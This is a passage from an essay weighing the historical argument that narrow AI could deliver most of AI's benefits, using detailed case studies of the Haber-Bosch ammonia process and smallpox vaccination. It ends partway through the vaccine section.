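# Historical Transformative Technologies and the Case for Narrow AI

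## The argument from history for narrow AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in the range of tasks they can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of protein molecules and does little else, while a current chatbot can write software, summarise a contract and plan a holiday. Several writers on AI safety argue that specialised systems like AlphaFold could supply most of the benefits people hope for from AI, so nobody needs to build a machine with a person's full intellectual range, which these writers consider dangerous. They base their case partly on historical technologies such as synthetic fertiliser, vaccines, the transistor and high-yield wheat, each of which does one specific thing and changed how billions of people live.

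A technology has narrow capability if it does one kind of task well and cannot do unrelated tasks. Narrow AI is AI built for one domain, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold for proteins. General AI can do most intellectual tasks that a skilled person can, including tasks its makers never had in mind. Most participants in the debate call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though some of them reserve the term for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

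### The steps

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Large gains in human welfare have come from specific technologies.
2. Each of those technologies does one thing, or a few closely related things.
3. So a technology does not need general ability in order to bring a very large gain.
4. Powerful narrow AI systems can either be the next such technologies or do the inventing that leads to them.
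5. So the next gains of this size can come without general AI.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the past, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 is a different kind of claim, which covers AI both as a finished product and as an inventor or an inventor's tool. A self-driving car is an example of the first, and the past is a fair guide to products because useful ones have mostly been specialised. A new cancer drug that researchers find with AI's help is an example of the second. Earlier drugs were specialised too, but we can't infer from this that narrow AI is enough to find new ones unless we know what kind of ability it took to find the earlier ones.

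Karl von Wendt (2023), in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, gave the argument in close to this form. All technical advances so far, von Wendt writes, served particular and relatively narrow purposes. A car cannot fly, a helicopter is no way to get to the supermarket, and a passenger drone, should one arrive, will not wash the dishes. The sum of such devices would still look like magic to someone from the 17th century. Von Wendt sees no sign that specialised technology is near its limit and expects specialised AI to carry on in the same way, with self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases. (That list contains both halves of step 4 without marking the difference.)

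Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said in Lisbon on 12 November 2024 that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *'Team Human' vs. AI*, 2024). He cited biotechnology as a precedent, because governments ruled out human cloning and companies still went on making vaccines. In *Engineering the future* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that people can have almost everything they want from AI without AGI, but concedes that some cures would come later.

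On the other side, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful general AI to compress decades of progress into a few years. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose digital agents that can substitute for human workers.

### Three senses of "narrow"

"Narrow" in step 2 can mean at least three things. A technology may be narrow in function if it does few things, in use if it serves few industries or activities, or in production if it could be made with a small range of knowledge and skill.

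A ballpoint pen has a very narrow function, which is to lay a line of ink on a surface, but its use is broad. Nurses, carpenters, schoolchildren and customs officers all carry one. Inventing it also took more knowledge than anyone could infer from its function. John Loud, an American, patented a pen with a rolling ball in 1888, but it was too coarse for ordinary writing. A good one took another half century. It needed an ink thick enough not to leak but fluid enough to follow the ball, and a ball and socket that fitted each other very closely. László Bíró, the Hungarian journalist who solved the problem in the 1930s, had noticed how fast newspaper ink dries, and worked on a suitable ink with his brother György, who knew chemistry.

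Step 2 is plausible as a claim about how the technologies function, but the part of step 4 about inventing needs a claim about how people invent them. The first claim doesn't support the second without evidence of how people actually came up with these technologies.

The economists' term "general-purpose technology" causes a separate confusion, because "general" here refers to breadth of use. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions; electricity is the standard example. The technology need not be intelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as transformative general-purpose technologies and still call them "normal", in contrast to pictures of AI as something like a separate species. So a person can believe that AI is a general-purpose technology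 without having a view on whether anyone should build general AI.

Both sides cite electricity as a precedent. Von Wendt grants that it has a broad range of applications, but points out that people need many specialised devices to generate, distribute and use it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay against pausing AI development, likens a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would formally have halted one technology but in practice threatened progress in most others. These two readings are compatible, because von Wendt's point is about how many functions each device has, while the essay's is about how many things came to depend on electricity. Neither is evidence of how wide a range of ability the electrical engineers needed.

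### Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI

Tegmark and Aguirre mostly defend "tool AI", which is not the same as narrow AI. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". People can therefore control tool AI by definition, and general AI fails to qualify only because nobody yet knows how to control it. Tegmark accepts that a company could sell its AGI if it worked out how to control it, much as a drug company may sell a medicine once regulators have approved it.

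Aguirre's definition is more useful because one can apply it without first settling what is controllable. It rests on a system's autonomy, generality and capability. Tool AI is AI under close human direction that does not combine high levels of all three. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but not very capable or autonomous, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is extremely capable but only at that game. Systems with high levels of two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them with major efforts to manage the risk. Tegmark seems to have since moved towards this scheme. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a later talk, reports that he describes controllable tools as systems with one or two of three "superpowers": intelligence within a domain, generality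 and autonomy.

A highly capable, fully general question-answering system counts as tool AI as long as it takes no actions of its own, but it is not narrow. The record of specialised technologies therefore supports the tool AI programme only in part. If a general but passive system succeeded, that would be a success for tool AI, but it would not support the claim that narrow AI is enough.

Tegmark's own technical proposal illustrates the gap. According to Nextgov, people would write the specification for a tool, and a powerful, untrusted AI would build the tool, write its code and produce a proof that the code meets the specification. People would need only to check the proof, which is far easier than finding it. The tools could be as narrow as one likes, but the system that makes them looks much broader if it is to produce tools for both medicine and road traffic.

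### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument from history is used to support two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that narrow tools can bring large benefits, and a few well-documented successes would establish it. The strong conclusion is that general problem-solving adds little to what narrow tools can bring. Because this is a comparison, historical evidence for it would have to show that general problem-solving contributed little to past technologies, or that narrow systems could now replace whatever it did contribute.

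Von Wendt stays close to the weak conclusion. In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, Von Wendt concedes that a system of many narrow AIs would be no match for one self-improving AGI, and that building the separate systems might be harder and more expensive. Von Wendt still prefers them, believing that nobody could control such an AGI and that it would very probably destroy humanity's future. The history of cars and electricity has no bearing on that judgement about risk. Von Wendt also makes a more ambitious claim, that narrow AIs "interacting with each other and with humans" could achieve almost anything, including inventing new technologies. But those humans are general problem-solvers, and the strong conclusion is about how much of the work would fall to them.

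Tegmark goes further and writes that AGI "does not add much value at the present time" beyond what tool AI will deliver. His examples are the Nobel Prize that had just been awarded for work on AlphaFold, fewer road deaths through autonomous driving, better energy technology and customised education. These are good evidence that tools can do a lot, but they don't show how much more a general system would do, so they do little to support the stronger claim. That claim is also limited to "the present time". Tegmark is content to wait a couple of decades for an AGI that people can control, so he presumably thinks it would have some value.

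Another argument for the strong conclusion is that general AI may not deliver what its builders promise. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, where she disputes the industry's claim that a superintelligent AI would cure the disease. If medicine faces limits that intelligence cannot overcome, a smarter machine would help less than one might think. The same limits would also hold back narrow AI, so the argument favors narrow AI only if they reduce the benefits of general AI more.

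Economists call such outside requirements complementary inputs, meaning other things a technology needs before it has its effect. Bíró's ink was a complementary input to Loud's rolling ball. Barnett argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machines, the hospital scanners, because they depend on other industries, including large-scale helium liquefaction.

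The words "come from" in Step 1 also raise a difficulty. Measuring how much a technology gave the world requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without it, including the substitutes people would have used. Without the ballpoint, people would have gone on using pencils and fountain pens. The ballpoint contributed only the savings in money, mess and trouble compared with those, which are worth much less than handwriting itself. Proponents of the argument from history rarely subtract the value of the substitutes, and the size of the gains they cite depends on doing so.

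### A dispute about the history of technology

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are largely about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the machines. The two Georgetown University political scientists divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a looser group who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics dispute the forecasts, while strong skeptics think such long-range forecasts are not worth making.

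They argue that three questions divide the camps: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They offer a simple scheme for the last question, comparing the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the points at which progress in one field has to wait for another. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and stays steady if the two grow at the same rate. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and progress keeps accelerating.

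Their best illustration is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with fast growth and then a plateau, but holds that successive technologies build on one another, so that the overall trend is exponential. Modis replies that the overall trend is itself an S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle of it. From the middle the two are hard to tell apart. Modis once fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and projected that use would level off at about 72 per cent; as Fisher and Severini note, it later reached about 92 per cent in the United States and was still rising. (Modis had described the projection as notional.)

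Kurzweil's distinction matters for narrow AI because the two sides look at history at different levels. Von Wendt looks at single devices and concludes that specialised devices suffice because each one is specialised. People who expect AI to compress decades into years look at the whole succession of devices and ask what sets its pace. A device can be as specialised as a ballpoint while the process of inventing new devices depends on people who carry ideas from one field to another.

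Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that answers to their three questions are beyond scientific proof. That is fair for curves that begin at the Big Bang, as Kurzweil's does, but less fair for the possibility of machine intelligence, where the evidence has grown a great deal since they wrote in January 2025. Many of the smaller underlying questions can be answered by ordinary historical research. For any given technology, we can find out what it does, and so whether step 2 holds for it. We can also find out who solved which part of the problem and what they had to know, which is the test of narrowness in making. Knowing what other inputs it needed, and how many years passed between the idea, the first working version and wide use, helps show how much sooner faster invention alone would have brought the benefits. Finally, we can check how people measured its effect and against what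 counterfactual, because a figure for lives saved or money gained is only as good as the estimate of what people would have done instead.

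## Synthetic ammonia

The second step of the argument is that transformative technologies each do one thing, and synthetic ammonia fits this about as well as any technology could. A factory takes in nitrogen and hydrogen and produces a single compound, most of which is used as fertiliser. Researchers credit synthetic ammonia with feeding nearly half of humanity. Its developers also left good records, which show where they were searching for a known target and where they had to work out what the problem was.

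### Nitrogen and the ammonia reaction

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins and DNA. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but plants cannot use it in that form, because a triple bond holds the two atoms of each molecule together and very little in nature can break it. Plants take up only "fixed" nitrogen, which has combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrate. Lightning fixes a little nitrogen, but bacteria fix much more, some of them in the roots of legumes such as peas and clover.

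Before synthetic fertiliser, farmers spread manure, rotated their crops with legumes and ploughed clover into the soil. Smil's *Nitrogen and Food Production* (2002) estimates that even the most intensive use of these methods supplied no more than 120 to 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. Chinese farmers in the early 20th century averaged about 50 kilograms, which fed some 5.5 people per hectare on a mostly vegetarian diet. Richer countries also bought nitrate from Chile, whose mines supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser until 1914, according to Travis's *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort* (2015). The British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat once the Chilean deposits were gone. Estimates of how long they would last ranged from two decades to over a century.

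The reaction that replaced the mines looks simple:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that the reaction runs both ways, with ammonia forming and breaking down until the two rates balance. Forming ammonia releases heat, so a high temperature shifts the balance back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. At room temperature the balance favours ammonia almost completely, but the reaction doesn't start because the nitrogen molecules don't split. A chemist can heat the gas to start the reaction, but then loses most of the ammonia.

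Pressure helps because four volumes of gas become two, and compression favours the side that takes up less room. Let a, n and h be the shares of ammonia, nitrogen and hydrogen in the gas at equilibrium, and P the total pressure. For ideal gases, a² / (n × h³) = K × P², where K depends only on the temperature. As long as there is little ammonia, n and h barely change, so a rises nearly in proportion to P, and a hundred times the pressure gives nearly a hundred times the ammonia. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up or shifting the equilibrium. It makes the reaction fast enough at a lower temperature, where the equilibrium favours ammonia more.

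### Haber's laboratory result

Several chemists tried to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen before Fritz Haber, a professor at Karlsruhe. Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had succeeded in 1900 with an iron wire as catalyst, until Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German dye company BASF, repeated the experiment and traced the ammonia to nitrogen already in the iron. Henri Le Châtelier patented a high-pressure process in 1901 but stopped when his apparatus blew up. Haber's own first measurements, at ordinary pressure and just over 1,000 °C, gave about 0.01 per cent ammonia, and he saw no industrial future in the process.

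Haber returned to ammonia because of a dispute with the physical chemist Walther Nernst, as Johnson (2022) recounts in *Making Ammonia*. Nernst had a new theorem that predicted even less ammonia than Haber had found. In 1907 he publicly attacked Haber's figures and proposed that Haber measure again under pressure. Haber and his English assistant Robert Le Rossignol did so at around 30 atmospheres, and calculated from the results that 200 atmospheres and 600 °C should yield about 8 per cent ammonia.

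They still needed a catalyst that worked fast enough at such a temperature. In March 1909 they found that osmium, a rare metal then used in lamp filaments, was surprisingly active. The Catalysis Society of Japan (2023) reports a result of 8 per cent ammonia at 547 °C and 175 atmospheres. *Production of Ammonia*, Haber and Le Rossignol's American patent (1910), describes practically the same conditions. In early July 1909 they showed BASF a working apparatus less than a metre high, which condensed the ammonia by cooling and recirculated the unused gas. A bolt gave way under the pressure, and Bosch left before the repair was finished. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw liquid ammonia drip out.

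### Hydrogen and the catalyst

BASF gave Bosch the job of scaling this up to a factory. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) names three problems his team had to solve first: obtaining cheap gases, finding a cheap and durable catalyst, and building an apparatus that could withstand the reaction conditions. They worked on all three at once.

Nitrogen was fairly easy to get from air, but hydrogen was harder to obtain and was still the largest part of ammonia's cost in 1932. Bosch's team examined every known way of making hydrogen and found that each was too expensive or gave a product that was too impure. They settled on water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide that forms when steam passes over hot coke. At first they separated the hydrogen by cooling the mixture until the other gases liquefied. Later they reacted the carbon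 monoxide with more steam over another new catalyst, which produced carbon dioxide and more hydrogen. About 2 per cent carbon monoxide remained, and because it ruins the ammonia catalyst, they had to wash it out with a copper solution under pressure.

Osmium was unsuitable for a factory because the world's supply was only a few kilograms and the metal turned into a vapour in contact with air. Uranium, which Haber had also found to work, could not tolerate traces of oxygen or water. Mittasch therefore set out to test a wide range of other materials. His colleague George Stern designed a small reactor that took about two grams of material, and BASF ran 24 of them day and night for years. Johnson writes that the laboratory tested 50 to 100 materials a week at full capacity.

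By January 1910, half a year after the demonstration, Mittasch had a mixed catalyst about as good as osmium. Travis counts over two thousand trials before iron with a suitable additive proved ideal. Bosch's figure of 20,000 also includes trials from the years of refinement. The final catalyst was porous iron with small amounts of alumina and alkali. The patent *Catalytic agent for use in producing ammonia* lists other additives that improve iron as a catalyst, including magnesium and the rare earths, and substances that poison it, such as carbon monoxide.

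A narrow search procedure could have done much of this. Every trial had the same form: put in a sample, run the gas through, measure the ammonia and see how long the activity lasts. A program that knew only the recipes and the results could have chosen the next sample, perhaps better than Mittasch's staff did. It would not have needed a theory of catalysis, because the chemists did not have one either. Tokyo Tech dates the first clear account of the mechanism to around 1940, and Stockholm University's *The Reaction Mechanism for Catalytic Ammonia Production Experimentally Determined* (2024) reports that nobody had been able to examine the catalyst's surface under real production conditions until recently. (Bosch did say that his team had a rough idea early on of why the additives worked, and that it helped them a good deal.)

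But somebody had to decide what to search. Haber had tried iron hundreds of times, but always in pure form, and in 1910 he wrote to BASF with some surprise that impure iron worked. A program confined to pure elements would have tested the same candidates and selected osmium. Mittasch's decision to include mixtures helped more than any number of extra trials on pure elements would have.

### The burst tubes

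Bosch expected the apparatus to be among the hardest parts, since industry had nothing like it. The closest equipment, used for liquefying air, was made of soldered copper and was useless at 600 °C. For the first production trial in 1910, his team used two steel tubes with walls about 30 millimetres thick, heated from outside. They put the tubes in a reinforced concrete chamber away from the rest of the works. Both tubes burst after 80 hours.

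The steel had swollen, and its inner layer had lost all elasticity. Bosch suspected a chemical attack, probably by nitrogen, because the literature described a brittle compound of iron and nitrogen, while hydrogen seemed harmless. But chemical analysis found no nitrogen in the damaged steel. Bosch then turned to metallography, the study of polished metal under a microscope. Chemical engineers hardly knew the technique, but Bosch knew it because he had begun his career as a metallurgist.

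Carbon steel consists of soft, pure iron strengthened by grains of a carbon-bearing structure called pearlite. The pearlite had disappeared from the inside of the burst tubes because hydrogen had entered the hot steel and removed the carbon. This should have left soft iron, but the metal was hard and brittle, which Bosch at first attributed to a brittle alloy of iron and hydrogen. Later work showed that the hydrogen and carbon had formed methane, which could not escape and cracked the steel from within.

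Bosch's team now knew why the steel failed, but not how to prevent it. Avoiding overheating only delayed the failure. Insulating the inside did not work either, because compressed hydrogen, which conducts heat very well, filled the insulation's pores. None of the metals that might have shielded the steel worked, because hydrogen either destroyed them or passed through them.

Bosch then stopped trying to keep hydrogen out of the reactor wall and instead used separate parts to hold the pressure and keep the gas in. A thin lining of soft steel, which has little carbon to lose, kept the gas in, and a strong steel jacket around it held the pressure. Hydrogen seeped through the lining, but grooves on the lining's outer face led it to small holes in the jacket, where it escaped before it could build up pressure and attack the jacket. Although the lining turned brittle, it was pressed so tightly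 against the jacket that it had no room to crack. BASF filed the patent in February 1911 and had a converter of this type running in March.

Nobody could have set a narrow search procedure to solve this problem in advance, because nobody knew the problem existed. If Bosch had acted on his first suspicion after the tubes burst, he would have looked for a steel that resists nitrogen. That would have been the wrong task, because ordinary steel already resists nitrogen. BASF later flushed the gap between the lining and the jacket with nitrogen to protect the steel.

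A narrow search was more useful once the cause was known. BASF kept testing and found alloy steels, such as those containing chromium or tungsten, that resisted hydrogen much better. It patented some in 1912 and 1913, and by 1932 its engineers were using them wherever a lining was awkward to fit. A faster search of alloys might have made Bosch's lining unnecessary. So only part of the repair required breadth. Someone had to doubt the first explanation, think to examine the steel as a metallurgist would, and see that the metal had to withstand hydrogen. That took knowledge of chemistry and metallurgy, not expertise in everything. One man at BASF happened to know both fields, though a chemist who thought to send the tube to a steel laboratory might also have found the cause.

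The jackets were still heated from outside, and they buckled and cracked, with a series of heavy explosions. The engineers solved this by burning a little hydrogen inside the reactor to heat it from within. The first compressors ran for half a day at most, and the plant took hours to recover from any stoppage. Developing 3,000-horsepower compressors that ran for six months took years. The team also had to invent most of the instruments they used to monitor the process. Bosch doubted that so many people had ever worked on a single problem.

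### From Oppau to the world's fields

Production began on 9 September 1913 at Oppau, near BASF's main works, at 20 tons of ammonia a day. The plant fixed about 7,300 tons of nitrogen in its first year (Slate 2013), a small fraction of what Germany already used. Germany consumed 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, of which Chilean nitrate supplied 116,000, ammonia from gasworks 92,000 and the new process 4,000, according to a German newspaper account that Travis reproduces.

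Ammonia production grew during the First World War because Germany needed nitric acid for explosives and, from December 1914, the British navy cut it off from Chilean nitrate. The government gave BASF a subsidy of six million marks to expand Oppau and later helped pay for a much larger works at Leuna, which shipped its first ammonia in April 1917. By the end of the war the two plants together made 650 tons a day.

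Farmers took much longer to adopt nitrogen fertiliser. Smil dates its rapid spread to the years after 1950. Worldwide use rose from less than half a million tons of nitrogen in 1900 to nearly 80 million by the late 1980s and just over 85 million a decade later, helped by new wheat and rice varieties that could use heavy doses. It has since risen further, but Sustainability by Numbers' *Is the world approaching 'peak fertilizer'?* finds that growth has almost stopped in the last five years.

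Development took five and a half years from March 1908, when BASF signed its contract with Haber. Almost four more decades passed before the use of nitrogen fertiliser began to grow rapidly worldwide. A quicker catalyst search could have saved little of the development time, because the good catalyst was ready more than three years before the factory.

### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

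The usual figure, just under half of humanity, comes from two sources that arrived at it differently.

Smil estimates that synthetic fertiliser supplied 44 to 51 per cent of the nitrogen that crops received in the mid-1990s. Crops, eaten directly or fed to animals, supplied about 85 per cent of the nitrogen in people's food, and pasture and fish supplied the rest. Multiplying these shares implies that about 40 per cent of the world's dietary protein depended on synthetic fertiliser.

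Smil also checks this against the farming of 1900, which used almost no fertiliser and fed 1,625 million people from 850 million hectares. The same yields on the 1,500 million hectares cultivated around 2000 would feed 2,900 million people, or 3,200 million with grazing and fisheries added. That is about half the population of the time, on a largely vegetarian diet. On the average diet of the 1990s, the figure would be 2,400 million, or 40 per cent. This is the share the world could feed without synthetic nitrogen, whereas the 40 per cent from nitrogen flows is the share of people who depend on it. The calculation from 1900 therefore implies a dependence of 50 to 60 per cent. It overstates the effect of nitrogen alone because it leaves out every other improvement in farming since 1900, such as better seeds, irrigation and machinery.

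Erisman, Sutton and Galloway (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, try to allow for those improvements by assuming that productivity would have risen by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000 without extra nitrogen. They conclude that nitrogen fertiliser fed 44 per cent of the world in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Their other figures allow a rough check. A hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. A 20 per cent increase on 1.9 gives about 2.3, which leaves 47 per cent of the 4.3 to nitrogen. This share depends heavily on the assumed 20 per cent, which nobody can observe. It would fall to 38 per cent if the other improvements had been worth 40 per cent, and rise to 56 per cent if they had been worth nothing.

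Later repetitions add little independent support. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) puts the published range at 40 to 50 per cent. Our World in Data's annual series keeps the share fixed at 48 per cent after 2008, though a separate estimate of 3.8 billion people for 2019 is consistent with that figure.

None of these figures is a count of people who would have starved. Stockholm University repeats a claim that the process saved around 4 billion lives by preventing mass starvation. Erisman and colleagues also give a figure of 4 billion, but theirs is the number of people born since 1908 whom nitrogen fertiliser has supported. Many of them would never have been born in a world with less food. Smil says that rich countries, which used about 35 per cent of the fertiliser, could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still feed themselves adequately,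 with less meat and fewer exports. But he thinks fertiliser makes the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet for at least a third of humanity, in the most populous poorer countries.

### What farmers would have used instead

All these estimates remove synthetic nitrogen without replacing it. Our World in Data does consider substitutes but finds them too weak. Legumes yielded less than half as much as cereals in 19th-century western Europe, and people eat fewer of them as they grow richer. Manure mostly recycles nitrogen already on the farm, and today's large herds exist partly because synthetic nitrogen grew their feed.

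That comparison leaves out the industrial rivals, two of which were selling fertiliser before Oppau opened. In Norway, Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde blew air through an electric arc, which made nitrogen combine with oxygen much as lightning does. Their process reached full commercial production in 1907, but the gas leaving the furnace was only 2 to 3 per cent nitric oxide, and the process used an enormous amount of power. The hydroelectric station built for their works at Rjukan was then the largest in the world.

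The cyanamide process was the more serious competitor. Manufacturers made calcium carbide from coal and lime in an electric furnace, then heated it in a stream of nitrogen to form calcium cyanamide, which farmers could spread directly on the soil. World output reached 120,000 tons in 1914, containing around 27,000 tons of nitrogen, several times what Oppau fixed in its first year. By 1918 Germany alone was making cyanamide at a rate of nearly 600,000 tons a year. At 20 to 23 per cent nitrogen, that contained 120,000 to 140,000 tons of nitrogen, compared with roughly 195,000 tons from Oppau and Leuna.

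So the world had another way to fix nitrogen on a large scale, and wartime Germany showed that it could grow quickly when cost mattered little. Cost mattered much more in peacetime, and the Haber-Bosch process (Haber's reaction in Bosch's plant) used far less energy and gave a cleaner product. BASF dropped the arc process for it in 1911. Without Haber-Bosch, fertiliser would probably have been more expensive and farmers would have used less, especially poor farmers. But they would still have had some, so the true loss would be smaller than 48 per cent of the world's food supply. Neither Smil nor Erisman and colleagues estimate how much smaller, which would require knowing how cheap cyanamide could have become with fifty more years of improvement.

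Someone other than Haber might have developed the same process. Le Châtelier had patented the idea, and Nernst was working with Griesheim-Elektron, a rival of Haber's partner BASF. Without Haber, synthetic ammonia would probably still have arrived, but some years later.

### Explosives and pollution

Ammonia is also the starting point for nitric acid, which is used to make TNT and most other military explosives. Erisman and colleagues connect the process with 100 to 150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the 20th century, and suggest that it denied the Allies a swift victory in the First World War. The death toll has the same weakness as the figure of 4 billion lives, because it isn't adjusted for what would have happened without the technology. Germany had a substitute in cyanamide, from which the chemical company Hoechst made most of its 375 tons of nitric acid a day in 1918, while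 BASF made 140 tons a day. Without Oppau and Leuna, the German army would have had far fewer shells, but it would still have had some.

The evidence on pollution is firmer. World agriculture used about 100 million tons of Haber-Bosch nitrogen in 2005, but people ate only 17 million tons of nitrogen in crops, dairy products and meat. About 40 per cent of the fertiliser nitrogen lost to the environment returns to the air as harmless nitrogen gas. The rest washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algal blooms, or drifts onto wild land, where a few fast-growing plants crowd out the others. Some becomes nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Losses grew as fertiliser became cheap and plentiful. Cereals captured about 80 per cent of the nitrogen applied to them in 1960 and about 30 per cent in 2000. Better farming practice can partly reverse this decline. American maize growers harvested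 42 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertiliser nitrogen in 1980 and 57 in 2000, according to Smil.

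## Vaccines against smallpox and COVID-19

Vaccines have an even narrower function than ammonia plants, since most protect against a single disease. Edward Jenner, an English doctor, tested the smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox kept killing people for another 181 years. In January 2020, scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine in two days, and hospitals were vaccinating the public before the end of the year.

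Vaccines prepare the immune system for a germ the body has not yet encountered. Certain white blood cells carry receptors that each fit one molecular shape. When a new germ invades, the few cells whose receptors happen to fit it multiply. Some release antibodies, proteins that stick to the germ and block it, and others kill infected cells. This takes a week or two, which can be too long. Some of the matching cells then survive for years and respond much faster to a second invasion. A vaccine supplies the shape without the disease, in the form of a weakened or dead germ, a milder relative, or a single piece of the germ. Cowpox is a milder relative of smallpox, similar enough that immunity to either virus protects against the other.

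### Jenner's trial

Before there was a vaccine, eighteenth-century doctors protected people against smallpox by variolation. They scratched matter from a patient's sores into a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a milder case and left the person immune. The fullest history is *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, published by the World Health Organization (WHO). All five authors had worked on the eradication campaign or on certifying its success. Fenner and colleagues report that in Boston's 1721 epidemic, 6 of 244 variolated people died, compared with 844 of the 5,980 who caught smallpox naturally.

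Jenner noticed that variolation had no effect on some of his country patients. These patients had already had cowpox, which milkers caught from sores on cows' teats. Dairy workers vaguely believed that cowpox protected them against smallpox, but older farmers told Jenner that this belief was new. He thought this was because few working people had been variolated until recently, so nobody had seen that cowpox made them resistant.

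Some people caught smallpox after having cowpox, and local doctors told Jenner that cowpox was unreliable protection. He found two explanations. Dairy workers used the name "cowpox" for several different eruptions, and only one of them protected against smallpox. Even that one failed if the infectious matter had deteriorated before it reached the person's skin. Counting everyone who reported having had "cowpox" would have made the protection look much weaker than it was.

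In May 1796 Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and put it into the arm of a boy, James Phipps. Some months later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. Others had inoculated people with cowpox before Jenner, but he tested the protection by deliberate exposure and published his results in 1798. He had no theory of immunity, and *40 Years without Smallpox* notes that viruses were not discovered until almost a century later.

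The benefit of the early vaccine should be measured against variolation. The Boston figures imply that about 6 per cent of residents without immunity died in 1752, when most patients caught smallpox naturally, and about 3 per cent in 1792, when almost all cases came from variolation. Variolated people could also start new outbreaks. Jenner's vaccine removed that danger and most of the remaining risk of death, so its benefit was large, but smaller than the whole toll of smallpox.

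### From the vaccine to eradication

Doctors across Europe and in the United States adopted vaccination within a few years. The vaccine was hard to transport because the virus had to stay alive. Between 1803 and 1805, a Spanish expedition carried it to Spain's American colonies and the Philippines by vaccinating orphans one after another, each with material from the previous child's sore.

The Soviet Union eliminated smallpox by 1936, and the other industrialised countries did so by the 1950s. Yet in 1967 the disease was still endemic in 31 countries or territories, where 10 to 15 million people a year caught it and 1.5 to 2 million died. Many people there had never been successfully vaccinated, partly because liquid vaccine lost its potency within days in the heat unless it was kept cold. Freeze-dried vaccine lasted more than a month at tropical temperatures if it had not yet been mixed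 with fluid.

Laboratories in France and the Dutch East Indies began making dried smallpox vaccine in the 1920s, and Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London found a commercially practical way to freeze-dry it in the 1950s. But much of what laboratories produced was poor. In 1967 WHO asked makers of freeze-dried vaccine how their last three batches had performed. Fenner and colleagues write that of the 59 laboratories that replied, only 16 reported that all three had passed the heat test, and 15 gave no result. D. A. Henderson, who ran WHO's smallpox unit from 1966 to 1977, recalls in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine meant for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. WHO got experienced producers to write a manual, sent consultants to the weaker laboratories and arranged independent testing. By 1973 all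 the vaccine met the standard.

The bifurcated needle allowed a vial of smallpox vaccine to serve four times as many people. Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories, an American drug company, had the idea in 1961 of grinding down the eye of a sewing needle to leave a two-pronged fork. The fork holds a drop of 0.0025 millilitres, a quarter of the usual dose, and the vaccinator jabs the skin 15 times within a circle about 5 millimetres across. In field tests, 98 to 100 per cent of first vaccinations succeeded. WHO switched to a harder steel so that vaccinators could sterilise the needles in a flame and reuse them. The needles cost WHO 5 dollars per thousand, and a villager could learn the method in about 15 minutes. Unknown to anyone at Wyeth, a book of 1817 had already recommended a similar tool, a lancet slit like a pen nib.

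The third change was in whom the teams vaccinated. The original plan was to carry out mass vaccination and search for the remaining cases towards the end. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, was still waiting for his vehicles when a missionary told his team about smallpox in a village. They borrowed transport and vaccinated the people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak stopped after 19 cases. Missionaries with their own radio network then helped the team look for other outbreaks, and the team contained two more in the same way. After that, an officer in each province collected weekly reports from clinics and radioed them to the regional capital. By the end of June 1967 transmission in the region appeared to have ended. Fenner and colleagues point out that the team had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people.

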